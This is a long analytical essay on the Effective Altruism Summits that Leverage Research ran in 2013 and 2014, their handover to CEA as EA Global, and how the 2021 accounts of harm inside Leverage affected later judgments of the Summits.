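# How the Effective Altruism Summits of 2013 and 2014 were reassessed after the criticism of Leverage Research

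## The Summits and the organisation that ran them

Leverage Research, a small research group in the San Francisco Bay Area, organised the first two Effective Altruism Summits, in the summers of 2013 and 2014. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to look for ways to do the most good. In 2015 Leverage passed the Summits to the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which turned them into EA Global, the conference series it still runs. A third Summit, separate from EA Global, took place in 2018. In 2021 former members of Leverage published critical accounts of life inside the group, and people in the movement asked again what part Leverage had played in its history.

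### Effective altruism in 2013

When the first Summit met, effective altruism was a handful of separate groups that had only recently begun to share a name. Two former investment analysts, Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, had founded GiveWell in 2007 to research charities full time, after finding that good data on what charities achieve often did not exist. In Oxford, the philosopher Toby Ord and two others launched Giving What We Can in 2009, a society whose members pledge a tenth of their income to effective charities. In 2011 William MacAskill and Ben Todd founded 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do good. The two Oxford groups then wanted a single legal charity above them so that they could pay staff. Seventeen people voted on its name and chose "Centre for Effective Altruism" (CEA). According to the EA Forum's *History of effective altruism*, the founders did not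 intend CEA to have a public presence, but "effective altruism" became the name of the movement.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), founded in 2000, worked on the risk that future artificial intelligence might pose to humanity. It had helped to create the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which ran workshops on better thinking and habits. Both belonged to what its members call the rationality community, which had grown up around the group blog LessWrong. Effective Animal Activism, a young charity evaluator for animal causes, had started as a project of 80,000 Hours.

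*Meetup : San Francisco* (2013), a notice for a talk two days before the first Summit, described a movement split between the Bay Area, where GiveWell, CFAR, MIRI and Leverage were based, and Oxford, where 80,000 Hours and its neighbours were. The movement also had few shared places online. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of effective altruism* records a blog that began in late June 2013, was open only to invited authors and carried a handful of posts. The EA Forum, the movement's own discussion site, did not open until 10 September 2014, five weeks after the second Summit, and volunteers ran it until CEA took it over in 2017.

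Leverage had already tried once to bring the movement together. Its founder, Geoff Anders, says that Leverage founded THINK (The High Impact Network), which he calls the first network of EA groups. According to the EA Forum's *THINK* entry, the network launched in August 2012 and had about 25 volunteers and a presence on about a dozen American campuses in its first two years. Activity then declined, and another organisation took over the chapters.

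### The 2013 Summit

The first Summit, a residential event closer to a summer camp than a conference, ran from 30 June to 6 July 2013. Holly Morgan's *Effective Altruism Summit*, a diary for the blog of the charity The Life You Can Save, describes living in one Bay Area house with 75 other effective altruists and sleeping in a second house down the road. *Greetings from the Executive Director*, by MIRI's Luke Muehlhauser (2013), places the event in Oakland and puts attendance at more than sixty. Muehlhauser's figure is a minimum and Morgan's is an attendee's round count, so it seems safe to say that between sixty and eighty people came.

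Attendees spent Sunday on icebreakers and introductions from eight organisations: Giving What We Can, The Life You Can Save, THINK, Effective Animal Activism, 80,000 Hours, CFAR, MIRI and Leverage itself. In the evening the philosopher Peter Singer, whose 1972 essay on famine relief inspired much of the movement, spoke over Skype about how to build a movement. Morgan took three lessons from the talk: Singer's argument for giving applies if even one charity is proven effective, newcomers need the ideas in an accessible form, and effective altruists should avoid infighting.

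The investor Peter Thiel came in person on Monday evening. Morgan noted at the time that Thiel had funded some of the groups in the room. Thiel argued that the world would gain more from inventing new technologies than from spreading existing ones. Morgan asked why technological progress was good at all, given what it had done to animals in factory farms, and Thiel replied that the shift would benefit everyone, including the developing world. Tuesday's sessions covered weighing evidence and choosing between causes, and Karnofsky gave a talk about GiveWell and took questions. The EA Forum's history lists Singer, Thiel, Karnofsky and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, as the keynote speakers.

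CFAR's sessions took up nearly half of the week. The Life You Can Save's *Effective Altruism Summit* diary records eleven sessions over three days in its entry for days four and five. In one, the trainers sent participants to a shopping mall to practise approaching strangers. One participant taught a stranger chess, another offered to put the first scratch on people's new phones, and Morgan lost $80 to salespeople. Other sessions covered procrastination and how to build habits by rehearsing a trigger and a response for ten minutes.

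The organisers chose to emphasise rationality training. CFAR's *Helping effective altruists be even more effective*, a blog post from later that summer, credits Leverage with having "masterminded" the event and quotes Anders on the reason for the invitation. Anders, who had attended a CFAR workshop in July 2012, called rationality an essential part of effective altruism and thought that many of CFAR's tools could each raise a person's effectiveness by 10% or more. The reasoning was that if every participant left with one new tool, the whole movement would have more impact. Anders offered no measurement to support the 10% figure, but the argument shows that Leverage thought a gathering of altruists should make participants more capable as well as let them meet.

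The attendees were glad to have met. Morgan wrote on the first day that the company alone would have been worth paying for, and on the last day listed new friends, productivity tricks and optimism about the EA groups working together among the takeaways. The list also included a wish to spend more effort on preventing interpersonal conflicts within the movement. A week after the Summit, Muehlhauser published an essay that began by saying how pleased he was to see all the major strands of the movement in one place and thanking Leverage for organising and hosting. He then sorted the movement into four focus areas: poverty reduction, the far future, animal suffering, and "meta" work that strengthens the movement itself. He placed Leverage in the last of these, as the group that ran the Summit and THINK and searched for mental techniques to make altruists more effective.

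These reactions came from insiders, as Morgan was writing for one of the organisations present and Muehlhauser ran another. Their enthusiasm is good evidence that the week went well and that people at the time credited Leverage for it. It is weak evidence about Leverage's other work, which few guests at a week-long event would have seen.

### The 2014 Summit

The format changed in the second year. The announcement, posted in March 2014, said that the first Summit had drawn leaders and members from all the major EA organisations and that they had gone home more inspired and more effective. The 2014 event was to be bigger and have two parts. A smaller Retreat, from 27 July to 1 August, would keep the intimacy of the previous year, and the Summit itself would follow as a weekend conference on 2 and 3 August. The Retreat, rather than the Summit, therefore continued the 2013 format.

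*Effective Altruism Summit is One Month Away* (2014), a follow-up post from July, said that 175 people would gather in Berkeley, the movement's largest meeting to that date. This was a forecast made while places were still on sale, not a count of attendance. The first survey of the movement, also in 2014, found 813 respondents who considered themselves members, so the organisers were planning for about a fifth of that number. The list of organisations had grown to include GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied threats to human survival.

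The organisers also said they especially wanted people who were new to the movement and not yet working in it full time. A ticket cost $600, with discounts for those who could not afford it, and according to the post, none of the organisations involved would profit.

Thiel spoke again in 2014. In an answer to DPiepgrass's (2022) question, *Did Peter Thiel give "the keynote address at an EA conference"?*, Evan Gaensbauer wrote that Thiel had been one of several keynote speakers in 2013 and the only one in 2014, and had for years been a major donor to both Leverage and MIRI. Gaensbauer was writing eight years after the event, but Timelines Wiki also lists Thiel among the 2014 speakers.

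Online commenters welcomed the announcement but had a few practical complaints. One person who had attended in 2013 told LessWrong readers that buying a ticket was a better use of their money than donating the same amount to their favourite charity. Others asked why a conference needed an application form, whether $600 was a lot, and why the dates were announced after some people had already booked their holidays. Nobody in these exchanges objected to Leverage as the host.

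### The handover to CEA

In 2015 the Summit changed its name and owner. *Save the date for EA Global in August*, that year's announcement, described the conference as "this year's Effective Altruism Summit which we're now calling Effective Altruism Global". There were now three gatherings instead of one, at Google's headquarters in the Bay Area from 31 July to 2 August, in Melbourne from 14 to 16 August, and at Oxford's business school from 28 to 30 August. Each had room for a few hundred people, and the organisers now estimated that the movement had several thousand members.

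CEA and Leverage broadly agree on how the series passed from one to the other. According to *Mistakes we've made*, CEA's public list of its failings, Leverage began the series and transferred it in 2015, and CEA then expanded it into EA Global, with help and input from Leverage in the first few years. Anders calls the Summits the precursors of EA Global and says that Leverage ran both Summits and the 2014 Retreat, then helped with operations in 2015. CEA's page gives no reason for the transfer.

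In the summer of 2015, a commenter in an EA Forum open thread defended CEA's investment in EA Global, despite having worried that CEA was becoming too centralised and elitist. The commenter argued that Leverage's two Summits had been a success, so CEA was taking over an event that already worked.

The series then grew quickly. Amy Labenz, executive producer of EA Global 2016, reported just over 1,000 attendees at that year's conference in Berkeley, about six times the number that Leverage had planned for two years earlier. By EA Global's tenth anniversary, CEA had run 24 of the conferences, and those since 2018 had drawn more than 18,000 attendees in total (CEA 2025). The anniversary post and CEA's year-by-year chronology, *Our history*, both start their accounts of EA Global in 2015. *Our history* does not mention the Summits or Leverage, and neither account mentions that the conference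 had a previous organiser.

### Leverage 1.0

Leverage Research, which ran the Summits, has published a long FAQ about its own past, last updated in January 2023. The FAQ treats the years from 1 January 2011 to 30 June 2019 as a single project, now known as Leverage 1.0. At its largest, the project had about 45 people. It took roughly 140 person-years of work and cost $3.8 million, or about $27,000 per person-year. The true figure was probably higher, because the cost covers only the non-profit organisations in the collaboration, while some of the 45 people worked in for-profit ones.

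The FAQ describes three ambitions that Leverage pursued at the same time. It wanted to be an open research centre, where talented people chose their own topics. It also wanted to start a cycle of human self-improvement, in which researchers would learn how minds work, use that knowledge to become better researchers, and so learn more. Finally, its members tried to take what they called "heroic responsibility", which meant treating no problem in the world as too hard or as somebody else's business.

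Psychology was central to this from early on. Anders had devised Connection Theory, a theory of human belief and action, in 2008, before founding Leverage. It came with charting, a way of drawing a person's beliefs and goals as boxes joined by arrows. In 2014 the group added belief reporting, an introspective method meant to let people test whether they really believe a statement. The researchers used these tools on themselves and one another to predict what would change a person's beliefs and behaviour, and then to try to cause that change.

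From April 2012, Leverage Research kept part of this work partly secret. According to the FAQ, it feared that others might misuse the results and wanted to protect the privacy of the people involved. This was more than a year before the first Summit, so by the time guests attended in 2013 and 2014, the host was open about wanting to help the movement but had already decided to keep some of its main research from the public. It also hoped to find recruits among the guests.

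The first Summit fell in what the FAQ describes as a period of exploration, which lasted until June 2014. In those years Leverage tried many lines of work and dropped several, including artificial general intelligence, which it judged too risky to pursue. In June 2014, weeks before the second Summit, it turned down the offer of a $10 million venture fund to concentrate on training people with the help of its psychology. By May 2015 it had focused its efforts on that aim. CEA took over the conference the same year. The FAQ does not connect the two events, but a group narrowing its focus to psychology had an obvious reason to give up a growing conference.

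Morgan and Muehlhauser both counted Leverage as an EA organisation, but its status is less clear than the lists of 2013 suggest. Anders later wrote that Leverage did not see itself as one and was "EA-friendly": it employed many effective altruists, let staff run EA projects, and helped build the movement, but did not ask individual effective altruists for money.

After 2015 the group kept growing and applied its training methods to its own members. In 2018 it began psychological work that it now calls intention research. According to Leverage Research, divisions between the teams widened until coordination broke down, and the new work appeared to be harming some researchers. In June 2019 the executive director dissolved the project. Staff received a month's notice, and some also received a little money to tide them over. Those who stayed rebuilt Leverage as a smaller institute, sometimes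 called Leverage 2.0, which began by studying the history of science.

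## What the 2021 accounts said and how Leverage answered

### The accounts of autumn 2021

In September 2021, two years after Leverage 1.0 dissolved, a LessWrong user called BayAreaHuman posted *Common knowledge about Leverage Research 1.0*. It listed things that people who had been in Leverage's circles took for granted but many others had never heard. BayAreaHuman said they were posting then because the reorganised Leverage was moving into "progress studies", the study of how science and technology advance. It had just received a small grant from Emergent Ventures, the economist Tyler Cowen's grant programme, and was looking for more money. BayAreaHuman wanted anyone judging the new Leverage to know about the old one.

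According to the post, perhaps half of the members lived in an apartment building that Leverage ran, and the group particularly encouraged new members to move in. Members signed agreements that barred them from publishing almost anything, and one received a stern reprimand for starting a personal blog about an unrelated subject. Everyone on the payroll had sessions with a "trainer", who judged their work and gave them something like therapy. Members understood that they were agreeing to be subjects in experiments on their minds and on the group. The stated plan was to work out how people and societies function, build power, and eventually take over American or world government so that humanity could coordinate better. Members told one another that nobody else had a plan that could work.

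BayAreaHuman compared these features with a published checklist for "high-demand groups", a term they thought more precise than "cult". They did not say whether Leverage had done more harm than good. They knew former members who felt severely harmed and others who thought the project was a deeply worthwhile experiment.

BayAreaHuman wrote anonymously, had been friends with a few members between 2016 and 2018, and did not feel harmed by Leverage. A LessWrong moderator vouched for BayAreaHuman in the comments. The post is therefore largely second-hand. It is stronger evidence about matters that many people could observe, such as housing, contracts and who supervised whom, than about what members privately believed. The post did not match some people's first-hand experience. One anonymous former employee remembered kind colleagues and the best intellectual environment of their life, and said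 that the worst part had been hostility from effective altruists and rationalists, including hate mail. The same person also knew of at least two former employees who had had seriously bad experiences.

Zoe Curzi, a former Leverage researcher, published *My Experience with Leverage Research* on 13 October 2021. The essay, more than eight thousand words long, covers her time there from 2017 to 2019 and describes a group that ran psychological experiments on its own members and had great power over their lives. Lydia Laurenson's *The Inside Story Of Leverage Research 1.0* (2026) quotes some of the starkest passages. Curzi wrote of "many months of near constant terror at being mentally invaded". She described praying for hours on most nights, for months, to rid herself of "demons" she felt she had picked up from other members. She also reported symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder and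 many of the symptoms on a list of post-cult after-effects.

The talk of demons dates from Leverage's intention research, which began in 2018. Some members came to believe that they could sense harmful mental "objects" in one another, and that these could spread unintentionally from person to person. "Demon" was one of their words for such an object. Tee Barnett, who spent time in Curzi's working group, told Laurenson that colleagues said he was passing objects on like a germ. They asked him to stop seeing a good friend, and he refused and left the group. Barnett's account appeared years after Curzi's essay, which may have coloured his memory, but he describes the same fear as someone whom others feared.

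Laurenson's reporting also supports the claim about power. Many members lived in buildings that Leverage's leaders controlled, and the visas of members from abroad depended on their jobs. A member who fell out with the group could lose their job, home and friends at once, and in some cases the right to stay in the country.

Curzi also reported that departing members signed an unofficial agreement not to speak badly of Leverage. A commenter under *Common knowledge about Leverage Research 1.0* asked to see the wording. The commenter would have been much less troubled by an agreement that forbade both praise and criticism than by one that forbade only criticism, because outsiders cannot form an accurate view of an employer if its former staff can praise it but not criticize it. If Curzi's description is right, the relative quiet between 2019 and 2021 is poor evidence that former members were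 content.

Curzi's essay begins three years after the second Summit and two years after CEA took over the series, so it does not cover the time when Leverage ran the conference. In the LessWrong thread *Zoe Curzi's Experience with Leverage Research* (2021), a commenter who had spent a couple of months at Leverage in 2014, the year of the second Summit, confirmed much of what she wrote. The commenter said members regarded human nature as almost endlessly changeable, worked about 80 hours a week, and meant to turn themselves into people like Elon Musk and take over the world. The commenter saw some imbalance of power and some insularity, but encountered no secrecy agreement or talk of demons, and got no solid impression of how Leverage affected people psychologically.

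The visitor was already a critic of Leverage and admitted writing an anonymous post about it in 2018. They had little reason to play down what they saw, so their not mentioning demons or secrecy agreements is some evidence that they encountered neither. The dates suggest that Leverage already had its ambition and its faith in psychology by 2014, and that the worst of what Curzi describes came later.

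Other commenters in the thread discussed the communities around Leverage. One worried that newcomers at community events trust anyone who seems important, because they cannot tell who represents the movement. Another thought that somebody should have investigated Leverage in depth several years earlier.

### Leverage's reply

Anders replied to Curzi's essay with a public letter. In it, he said Leverage would reimburse former members for therapy they had paid for and publish more about its intention research. He also named intermediaries for people who did not trust Leverage enough to approach it directly, and announced that Leverage would publicly dissociate itself from the rationality community.

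Leverage then opened the Experiences Inquiry, an internal investigation into how members had fared between 2011 and 2019. It contacted everyone from Leverage 1.0 and published a report in April 2022. According to Leverage Research's FAQ, the inquiry found that people's experiences were generally positive, but that an estimated three to five of about 45 people had very negative ones. The inquiry identified nine factors and seven mistakes that had contributed to the very negative experiences.

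The mistakes were mostly organisational and cultural. Leverage had no specific vision for itself, gave its teams too little central organisation and support, and engaged too little with the public. Its members disdained conventional wisdom, tolerated too much conflict, gave too little weight to whether a person suited the project, and relied too heavily on psychological solutions. The FAQ attributes the bad experiences more broadly to disappointment at the project's collapse, the conflicts near its end, and the effects of intention research. It also concedes that Anders, as leader, had little management skill or experience.

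In its brief FAQ response to Curzi, Leverage accepts that she had negative experiences but disputes her account "on much of the substance and implication". It does not list the statements it considers false, so readers cannot check the rebuttal claim by claim. Leverage does confirm several general features that the critics described: the secrecy policies, the long hours, the lack of separation between work and life, and the use of psychological methods on the researchers themselves.

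Leverage questions its critics' motives. It lists BayAreaHuman's post among the "reputational attacks" it suffered in 2021 while applying for a grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. It describes them as part of a rivalry with LessWrong rationalists over donors, and attributes its separate conflict with effective altruists to competition for staff. In its FAQ, Leverage also accuses Oliver Habryka, who leads the team behind LessWrong and then managed the fund, of saying privately that he did not want rationalist funders to support Leverage.

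BayAreaHuman had openly said that Leverage's search for funding prompted the post, so the two sides agree about the timing but disagree about what it means. A wish to influence funders would be a reason to check the list carefully, but it doesn't affect whether members lived in Leverage's building or signed its agreements.

Leverage prefers the account by Cathleen, its former head of operations, who publishes under her first name. In December 2021 she posted *In Defense of Attempting Hard Things*, an essay covering 2012 to 2019 that one reader estimated would take several hours to read. The FAQ calls it the most extensive and accurate account so far. Cathleen argued that a small group of untrained people had learned a remarkable amount about the mind, and that outsiders mistook deliberate exploration for delusion. She thought strange findings were to be expected because, as she wrote in a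 passage that Laurenson quotes, "Psychology is a wild thing".

The FAQ counts Cathleen, like Curzi, among the people who had very negative experiences. Leverage's preference for Cathleen's essay may therefore not simply be a preference for a loyal manager over a disaffected researcher, although her seniority does matter. Her essay stresses what members lost when the project ended, and describes how hard the final conflict and the dissolution were for those who had relied on Leverage for their friends, income, reputation and life plans. Curzi agrees that Leverage was hard on members, but puts more emphasis on how the project affected them while it lasted.

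Cathleen's readers on LessWrong appreciated the detail about daily life. Some felt more sympathy for the people involved but were no more confident in the discoveries, because they still had not seen published results supporting them.

### How much weight the inquiry can bear

Leverage was investigating itself. Its founder was still at the institute, which was trying to win public trust and raise money. Investigators in that position can be honest about management failures, as these were, and still be reluctant to blame particular people.

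Incomplete participation also weakened the report, which acknowledged that some people had declined to speak and that they might include those with the worst experiences. People who feel harmed by an organisation have an obvious reason not to confide in it, so the refusals are unlikely to be random. One LessWrong commenter who had supported Curzi from the start found three to five people a plausible number, but thought the report gave too little weight to the refusals. It seems best to treat the figure as a cautious lower estimate.

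Three to five people out of 45 is about 7 to 11%, but the share must have been higher, perhaps much higher, among those who took part in the late psychology work. Leverage Research places the bad experiences especially in 2018 and 2019 and ties many of them to intention research, so people who had left by then, or who were working on something else, faced little of that risk. The FAQ gives no number for those who took part in the late psychology work.

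Several former members told Laurenson that the inquiry had bitterly disappointed them. Two of them, Emily Crotteau and James Dama, had taken part hoping to hold Leverage to account and now feel that the inquiry "whitewashed" the project.

An episode from Crotteau's time there may help explain the complaint. On 4 July 2018, she called a meeting about the safety of "bodywork", a practice in which one person touched another while both paid attention to what was going on in their minds. Crotteau had listed harms such as severe headaches, nausea and fear, and colleagues at the meeting added panic attacks, paralysis and rashes. Crotteau recommended slowing down. By her account, Anders then rebuked her for making people less willing to experiment. Anders told Laurenson that he had believed Crotteau and her friends were trying to monopolise bodywork.

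Whichever of them is right about the motive, members were discussing serious side effects almost a year before the project closed. None of the seven mistakes the FAQ lists is about how leaders responded to warnings. A former member who wanted to know who had ignored what, and when, could fairly find the report evasive, though "whitewash" may be too strong a word for one that admits so much about the organisation.

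### Laurenson's article and its reception

Laurenson, who is unusually close to her subjects, published her long, professionally fact-checked article on Substack on 1 July 2026. In *The Story Behind 'The Inside Story Of Leverage Research 1.0'* (2026), she explains that *New York Magazine* contracted her to write it in 2024. She withdrew it after about two years and a dozen drafts because she felt that any version she could publish there would be subtly hostile to Leverage, the communities around it, and a spiritual outlook she shared with some of its members.

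Laurenson then hired two fact-checkers and got a free legal review from Substack. She expected her costs to be $15,000 at most, but the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which also figures in Leverage's complaint about Habryka, gave her $35,000. Jaan Tallinn, an early donor to Leverage, finances the fund, but she says she was told that he had no part in the grant. She recorded sixteen interviews with Anders and gave him copies. She did not let anyone in the story see a draft or approve quotations.

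Laurenson is open about her friendships. Anders and other members had encouraged her to write about Leverage since early 2021. Dama, whose recruitment opens the article, is a close friend. Laurenson had also done some paid work for a coaching programme that Crotteau and Barnett founded, though she turned down larger offers of money from former members. Other writers told her she was too close to the story. She partly agrees, but argues that her sources would never have trusted a stranger with the story.

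These ties would not all bias the article in the same direction, since Anders defends much of the project and Dama feels badly hurt by it. Like many of her sources, Laurenson believes the group had found something real, and that belief probably affects the article more than any single friendship does.

The article adds a good deal of evidence, including a warning that recruiters gave to candidates in 2016. According to the internal handbook, self-improvement could be painful and had apparent side effects, including shaking, severe depression and paranoia. The warning gave recruits some notice of what they were agreeing to, and it shows that Leverage knew about serious effects two years before intention research began.

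Laurenson found that former colleagues expressed sympathy for Curzi, and some were grateful that her essay had broken the silence, but many thought it described other people inaccurately. Some admitted using the word "séance" but said she had misrepresented what it referred to. One member of her own working group said that many of the details she gave were the opposite of what had happened. Curzi declined to comment for the article.

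The sharpest factual dispute is over Curzi's belief that at least one person had suffered a "psychic break", which Laurenson takes to mean a psychotic break. Laurenson found little evidence for it. The person Curzi most likely meant denied it, that person's boss remembered them performing normally at work, and nobody claimed that a professional had diagnosed one.

The person's own denial deserves weight, but the other two points are weaker. Few people at Leverage had professional training in psychology, and strange talk was common there, so nobody may have thought to seek a diagnosis. A commenter under *Common knowledge about Leverage Research 1.0* wrote in 2021 that people often miss quite blatant psychotic episodes in someone they know because they take the odd remarks for metaphor. Habryka, who had interned at Leverage, says that several people there clearly had what he would call psychotic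 breaks, but without medical evidence the question remains open.

Habryka wrote on Twitter that the article was mediocre overall. He thought almost everything in it was literally true and recommended it to anyone collecting facts about Leverage, but not to readers who wanted a reasonable summary. In his view, it emphasized the wrong things and told a story in which Leverage fell apart because it encountered ancient magic and none of its members were at fault.

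Habryka has his own history with Leverage, and the FAQ names him as an opponent, but Laurenson's comments on her own work support his objection. She writes in the article that she could not help framing the story through her spiritual beliefs, and she writes in the companion piece that fact-checking cannot protect against problems of framing. Habryka is less fair about fault, because the article does report Anders's rebuke of Crotteau and other failures of leadership.

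The article gives the least detail on Leverage's place in effective altruism. It covers the first Summit in a few sentences and calls it by its later name, EA Global. Habryka's most specific complaint is that the article leaves out how Leverage dealt with other organisations, including what he describes as an attempt to take over CEA.

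## Whether the Summits were a contribution, a recruiting ground or both

The Summits were the most visible thing Leverage did for effective altruism. Whether they left the movement better off is a separate question from whether Leverage used them to find staff. Both could be true, just as a university department can host a useful conference and also hire two of the speakers.

### Who founded the movement's conferences

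CEA is the best witness to Leverage's contribution, because it broke with Leverage and has little reason to exaggerate Leverage's part in CEA's own flagship event. CEA acknowledges that "Leverage began the EA conference series" in a background note on its list of mistakes, under an entry on the Pareto Fellowship, a 2016 CEA summer programme that drew complaints. In the same note, CEA says that working with Leverage caused significant disagreement among its staff and that it decided to stop. CEA does not list taking over the series as a mistake, but it does not say how valuable the Summits were either.

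Others have made stronger claims about the Summits. Anders called the 2013 Summit the first large EA conference, and a later EA Forum post called the two Summits the first EA conferences of any kind. Larissa Hesketh-Rowe, who ran CEA in 2018 and joined Leverage in 2019, was more careful in a 2019 EA Forum update on Leverage's history, crediting the group with "some of the first EA conferences".

Giving What We Can used to hold weekends away in Wales, which an EA Forum commenter called "effectively the first EA conferences" and said came before EA Global. The commenter gave no dates or attendance figures, and EA Global only began in 2015, so the comment does not establish that the weekends preceded the 2013 Summit. They may well have done, as Giving What We Can had existed since 2009. However, one group ran the weekends, while eight organisations introduced themselves at the week-long Summit.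 It seems fair to call the 2013 Summit the first known gathering of all the movement's main strands, but too strong to call it the first EA conference without qualification.

Laurenson writes that Leverage's team "created EA Global", but CEA built that series. CEA's own chronology, however, gives Leverage too little credit.

It is harder to say how much the early Summits mattered. Kaufman (2023), in *When Did EA Start?*, argued that the EA movement did not exist at the beginning of 2008 but clearly did by 2012. A commenter, John Maxwell, replied that the early Summits "were pretty important". Kaufman answered that the summer of 2013 was too late to be the movement's start, though one could argue that the Summit was important for its growth. Maxwell then suggested that effective altruism might have developed without making in-person meetings a major activity, as some other movements have.

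That last suggestion is probably the best case for the Summits. They did not start the movement, but they may have given it the habit of gathering. Nobody can check this, and CEA was willing to run a conference by 2015, so without Leverage the movement might have had much the same series a year or two later. Leverage would then have contributed a head start when the movement was small, which is worth something but less than the whole of EA Global.

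### What Leverage hoped to gain

Leverage Research gives three reasons for its early movement building: to do good directly, to help effective altruism grow for the movement's own sake, and to find talented people to hire. It blames the third for its conflict with the movement. It says EA leaders had trouble hiring the people they wanted, in "a few cases" because Leverage was competing for the same person. The admission that it was recruiting is credible, because Leverage had no obvious reason to invent that motive. The number of cases is less certain, because Leverage has an interest in making it seem small.

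The motive is easy to understand, because a week in a house full of ambitious altruists would have been very useful to Leverage's recruiting. It wanted people who would persist against opposition, cope with large changes in their view of the world and enjoy intellectual disagreement. Few candidates qualified, so staff searched whole communities and travelled abroad to find them instead of advertising posts and waiting for applicants.

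Leverage's earlier explanation, which Hesketh-Rowe wrote in 2019, did not give hiring as a motive for the conferences. Hesketh-Rowe wrote that Leverage had wanted to meet like-minded people and increase the number working on important problems. By this account, Leverage's leaders thought other organisations worried too much about the movement's brand and about growing too fast. They concluded that nobody else would give movement building enough priority and took "unilateral action", which included running conferences. Hesketh-Rowe apologised for this and said Leverage should have kept trying to talk to the other organisations.

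The apology may refer mainly to later events, since it gives no dates and "unilateral" is an odd word for the 2013 Summit, where seven other organisations presented their work. But it does show that Leverage and those around it disagreed about whether faster growth was good, and anyone who thought it was not would have valued the Summits less from the start.

The most detailed allegations about recruiting date from August 2018, when *Leverage Research* (throwaway, 2018), a pseudonymous post, listed "basic facts" about the group. It alleged that Leverage sent staff to recruit specific lists of people from the movement, and that the group had "mind-maps", drawn by charting, for a substantial fraction of its prospective staff and donors. Anders replied that Leverage definitely recruited at EA events, although most effective altruists would be better off working elsewhere, and that any organisation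 ought to seek out good candidates. A year later, in the same thread, Hesketh-Rowe confirmed that staff had gone to EA and other events with lists of people who might make good hires.

The lists seem fairly ordinary, since recruiters at most conferences have somebody in mind, but mapping a candidate's mind is unusual. Anders said that people asked for the maps, usually watched and corrected them as they were made, and could rely on strict privacy rules. He also said that Leverage stopped making full maps in 2015, so the practice was current during the Summits. None of these statements shows that a mapping session took place at a Summit.

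None of these sources gives the number of people Leverage hired through the Summits, either. Leverage Research gives a figure only for the Pareto Fellowship, where it hired four of the 18 fellows. It cannot have hired very many people through the Summits, because it stayed small and recruited in many other places.

The individual histories in Laurenson's article do not identify anyone whom Leverage recruited at the Summits. Nevin Freeman, Leverage's fifth employee, found the movement through LessWrong and a fellowship at MIRI. Emily Crotteau volunteered at EA Global in 2015, where several EA organisations tried to hire her, and she chose Leverage. Her case shows that Leverage competed for talent and that others were recruiting at the same conference. But CEA had taken over the series by then, and a reader could count Crotteau as a recruit from the Summits only because Laurenson calls the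 2013 event "EA Global".

### Whether the recruiting cancelled the contribution

A movement loses something when an organisation hires people who would otherwise have done good work elsewhere in it. Anders accepted this in 2018, but argued that even if Leverage's research was worthless, its movement building alone would make it better than an average charity. He thought this would hold even after subtracting what its employees might have done on other EA projects. He based this on estimates by the Local Effective Altruism Network, which supports EA groups, but left readers to do the calculation.

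One commenter guessed that Leverage had spent about 3% of its time on movement building. Assuming its research was worthless, the commenter reasoned that Leverage would do net harm if more than 3% of its staff would otherwise have worked at other EA organisations. The commenter thought this likely, because Leverage looked for ambitious altruists at EA events and other organisations were short of good people.

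The commenter's threshold of 3% depends on the unstated assumption that an hour of Leverage's movement building was worth the same as an hour of work at another EA organisation. On that assumption, Leverage comes out ahead only if less than 3% of its staff were people whom other EA organisations lost. The threshold rises in proportion to the value of Leverage's movement building, so if an hour spent on the first Summits was worth ten hours of ordinary EA work, the threshold is 30%.

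A value above 1 is plausible because the movement had hardly any other places to meet, but nobody has measured it, and the 3% was also a guess. The commenter did not really believe the research was worthless and thought Leverage's overall effect could be positive.

The calculation also covers everything Leverage did up to 2018. The balance is probably better for the Summits alone. The talent lost through them is only the people Leverage hired because of them, while the benefits include whatever the other organisations gained from the same week, perhaps even hires of their own.

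### How opinion moved

In 2018 even a severe critic, posting as throwaway, counted the Summits in Leverage's favour, listing them among its larger outputs with early work on choosing between causes and a class that CFAR had adopted. The critic considered these outputs meagre for more than 100 person-years of work and over $2 million. In a comment under the post, throwaway advised effective altruists not to engage with Leverage or with Paradigm Academy, its for-profit sister organisation, which was about to host the 2018 Summit. The comment advised anyone who went anyway to keep in touch with friends and mentors and be wary of recruitment. It cited the Pareto Fellowship as grounds for this warning, not the Summits of 2013 and 2014.

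Others in the thread under *Leverage Research* made a similar distinction. A former chief executive of CEA thought Leverage had contributed to effective altruism and would continue to, but did not consider it a good use of the movement's time or money. The same person found the hostility towards Leverage unwarranted. Another commenter could not understand why Leverage published so little research but was happy to see its movement-building work.

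The 2014 visitor to Leverage who supported much of Curzi's account in October 2021 had also written the 2018 list. In their comment under *Zoe Curzi's Experience with Leverage Research*, they explained that they had hidden their identity to avoid trouble with friends who were more involved in the group. On a rough scale of how much an organisation can distort people's sense of reality, they gave Leverage about nine and gave MIRI, CFAR, CEA and the other places they compared it with no more than seven. They rated Leverage's output two out of ten and said it was overdetermined that Leverage was "a really bad org". The comment doesn't mention the Summits, although the visitor had been at Leverage in the year of the second one.

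Some years later, another EA Forum post called Leverage a cult and asked somebody to investigate its "infiltration" of effective altruism. Its account began with the two Summits, followed by Leverage's help with EA Global, the Pareto Fellowship and an alleged takeover of CEA.

The post offered no new evidence about 2013 or 2014. "Infiltration" suggests that Leverage entered the movement under a false identity or with a hidden plan to control it, and neither fits the Summits well. Leverage hosted the first one under its own name, introduced itself alongside the other organisations, and gave the series away after two years. A group trying to control the movement would have had good reason to keep its largest meeting. Leverage's secrecy about its research is some reason for suspicion, but the case for infiltration has to be based on what Leverage did after 2014.

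### Whether the later harm counts against the Summits

The case against the Summits as a recruiting ground depends on an argument that critics seldom spell out:

1. Leverage ran the Summits.
2. Leverage used its movement building to recruit.
3. Leverage later harmed some of its members.
4. Therefore the Summits were a channel through which people came to harm.

Nobody disputes that Leverage Research ran the Summits, and Leverage says it built the movement partly to find staff. It also accepts that some members had very bad experiences, but disputes much of Curzi's account of the harm.

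Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion does not follow unless at least one of the people harmed joined because of a Summit, and none of the accounts identifies such a person. The organisers would be to blame only if they also knew, or were in a position to know, that they were drawing people into something dangerous.

The dates make both of these harder to establish. Someone recruited at a Summit in 2013 or 2014 would have had to stay about four years or more to be there for the worst experiences, in 2018 and 2019. This is possible, since a few members did stay that long. One was Cathleen, the former head of operations, but her account starts before the first Summit.

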